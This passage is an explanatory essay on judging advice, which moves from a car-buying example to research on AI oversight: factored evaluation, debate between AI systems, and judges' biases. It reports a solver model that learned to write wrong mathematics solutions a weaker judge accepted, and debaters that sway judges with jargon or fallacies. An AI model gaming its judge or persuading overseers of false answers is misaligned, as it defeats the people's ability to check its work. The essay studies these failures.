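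The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), which is about how people could evaluate safety research done by AI systems. People can evaluate an output, such as a piece of research, or the process that produced it, such as the AI system and how its developers made it. He notes that most real evaluation mixes the two.

Under this distinction, an adviser's written reasons are part of his output. A driver who checks his arithmetic is evaluating the output. If she asks who pays him, or whether he looked at the repair register before or after he chose a car, she is evaluating the process. She needs to do some of both, because a written argument doesn't always reflect how careful the adviser was. He may have copied a good argument without much care, or been careful but explained himself badly.

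### Breaking a recommendation into small claims

Ought proposed factored evaluation, a way to check an output that is too complicated to judge as a whole. The client asks simpler questions whose answers would help her judge the recommendation. If she can't judge those answers either, she asks simpler questions about them, and continues until she reaches questions she can settle herself. Different people can do different parts, each seeing only one question and its answers. Ought tried this with judges who had to decide whether a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice could have worked. They had to do so without reading the article about the plan. The talk describes the design but doesn't include how often the judges were right.

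Suppose an adviser says, "Buy car A, because it will cost less than car B over ten years." The table breaks this advice into claims, with invented figures.

| Claim | Effect on car A's advantage | What the client can check now | What nobody can check yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A costs €2,000 more to buy | −€2,000 | Dealers' quotes | Nothing |
| Car A uses 1.5 litres less per 100 km, she will drive 15,000 km a year, and petrol will average €1.80 a litre | +€4,050 | Other owners' consumption, her past mileage, today's price | Her future mileage and future petrol prices |
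| Car A's repairs cost €100 a year less | +€1,000 | Bills for older cars of both models | Whether new ones will last as well |
| Car A's insurance costs €50 a year more | −€500 | Quotes for the first year | The other nine premiums |
| Car A will sell for €500 more after ten years | +€500 | Prices of ten-year-old cars | The used-car market in ten years |

The total favours car A by €3,050, and she can check the addition in a minute. Four of the five lines include something nobody can check today, but she doesn't need exact figures. If petrol averages only €0.90, car A still comes out €1,025 ahead. If the other estimates are right, car A loses only if its repairs cost over €205 a year more than car B's. The adviser expects them to cost €100 a year less, and she can ask whether the repair records make an error that large plausible. The breakdown can't make the recommendation certain, but it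 shows her which uncertainties could change it.

It also assumes that low cost is what she wants, and only she can judge that.

Checking every line in the table would not reveal a missing one. If car A will need a new €4,000 battery in its ninth year and the table omits this, car B is actually €950 cheaper, even though every claim in the table is true.

Errors do more damage when the claims form a chain than when they are items in a sum. A small mistake about insurance hardly changes the total above. But if an argument works only when ten independent claims are all true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the argument has only about a 60% chance of holding. A client who finds each step convincing may not notice how much doubt has built up.

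The checks can fail too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking an AI system's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. But extra rounds add very little if the person misunderstands the claim in the same way each time.

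### Two advisers who argue opposite sides

Someone with a reason to look for the missing battery would be more likely to find it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to point out what the other has left out or got wrong. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

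Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from a university debate team. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. With a single adviser, 52% of judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% arose because the debater with the right answer had missed an argument or evidence. With more skilful advisers, the first kind of error should become more common and the second less common. But debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human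 debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Making the single adviser more persuasive made AI judges less accurate, but making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly reports that judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and were wrong more often as a result.

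In the story experiments, a debate can help just by showing the judge the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and others, 2024) therefore included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser, and it did not consistently do better than a judge who answered alone.

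### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 added

Clients often already have an opinion on a question, unlike the readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge read one exchange. When it was a debate, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each.

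The table shows the share of human judges' answers that were correct. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for people who later heard a single adviser.

| Experiment | Before or without advice | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
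| Carro and colleagues, little-known topics | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Debate finished about nine or ten points ahead every time. The two newer experiments also show that it can correct some false beliefs, while a single adviser who is wrong half the time leaves people no better off on average. But the last row is weak evidence that debate beats a single adviser. Its percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap. The debate group's own improvement is less likely to be luck (*p* = 0.028), but 58% is still not much better than guessing.

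Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each verdict by the person's confidence, groups were right 65% of the time after a debate. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

Rahman and colleagues show why relying on a single adviser is risky. The adviser persuaded the judge over 75% of the time when he was right and the judge had started out wrong, but also 51% of the time when he was wrong and the judge had started out right. Judges who had heard only him were also badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231.

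The single adviser in all of these comparisons is much less reliable than most clients would accept. If a real adviser is right 90% of the time, a client who always follows him will do better than any group of judges in the table. The experiments therefore support hearing an opponent when a client has no idea whether to trust her adviser, but they don't show that she should replace a good adviser with a debate.

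Debate helps AI judges less dependably. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments on code and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

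A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same holds for human clients, a driver could get most of the benefit of a debate by showing one adviser's recommendation to another and asking what is wrong with it.

The earlier experiments tested whether debate helps a judge choose an answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes a better reward for training. One model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. At first the solver improved, but then it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked about two points higher,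 at 74.7%, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so preventing the fall may matter more than the two extra points.

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers knew but the judges couldn't check, since researchers need the answers to score the judges. Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that their findings carry over to less checkable tasks. Advice about the future calls for particular caution. Debaters in the story experiments could quote a text that contained the answer, and the judge could trust the quotation. Two car advisers can quote a repair register, so a debate may well expose a wrong figure or a missing battery. But neither can quote the price of petrol in eight years, and an opponent can only point out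 that the other's forecast is a guess.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Judging advisers by their reasoning gives them a motive to make it sound good. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories to measure how much this can matter. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote only one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which means getting the judge to fix on an early piece of information. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong.

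Before the experiment, the researchers had discarded rewritten debates that didn't sway any of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. But training an AI system to win debates would apply a similar selection, because it strengthens whatever has worked on the judge.

Defenders of debate can reply that persuasion need not favour the wrong side. As Khan and colleagues' debaters became more persuasive, they gained more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. But those debates used verified quotations and strict word limits, and such rules seem to matter a great deal. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials without word limits, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake.

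A rule can only prevent a trick that somebody has noticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, AI systems' research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Adding judges would not help if they all shared the same flaw. This is a reason to use a debate to find claims worth checking, and to give less weight to which side seems to have won. Goldman's layperson, who can't assess an expert's premises, is safest when the dispute depends on a fact she can look up.

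### Reasons that are not the real ones

An adviser may recommend car A because of the commission and then explain that it is economical. He may not know he is doing this. Four students in Baron and Hershey's study said they had not taken outcomes into account, yet all four had rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good.

This matters less for steps the client can check herself. If car A does use less fuel, it doesn't matter why the adviser mentioned it. It matters more for whatever she takes on trust, such as his choice of which costs to include. His explanation is poor evidence about those parts, and she would learn more by seeing whether his recommendation changes with the commission, as in the test for AI assistants. An AI system's written reasons need the same caution. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge couldn't see how the models worked out their answers, only a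 finished solution or critique.

### Judgement that experts cannot explain

Some experts know more than they can explain. Helzner gives the example of a senior insurance adjuster who has never written down a rule for sorting claims, but whose experience, training and professional norms guide how she reads the evidence. A client who accepts only advice that comes with a complete argument may reject her sound judgement and follow a worse adviser who explains himself well.

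Whether a client should trust an expert's unexplained intuition depends on how the expert learned. An expert who has had plenty of feedback, like the fire commanders Kahneman and Klein describe, usually has a track record too. If somebody has kept that record, a client can trust her intuition without an explanation. A careers adviser with a strong feeling that a nurse should become a teacher has had little such feedback. She may still be right, but the nurse has good reason to ask her for an argument.
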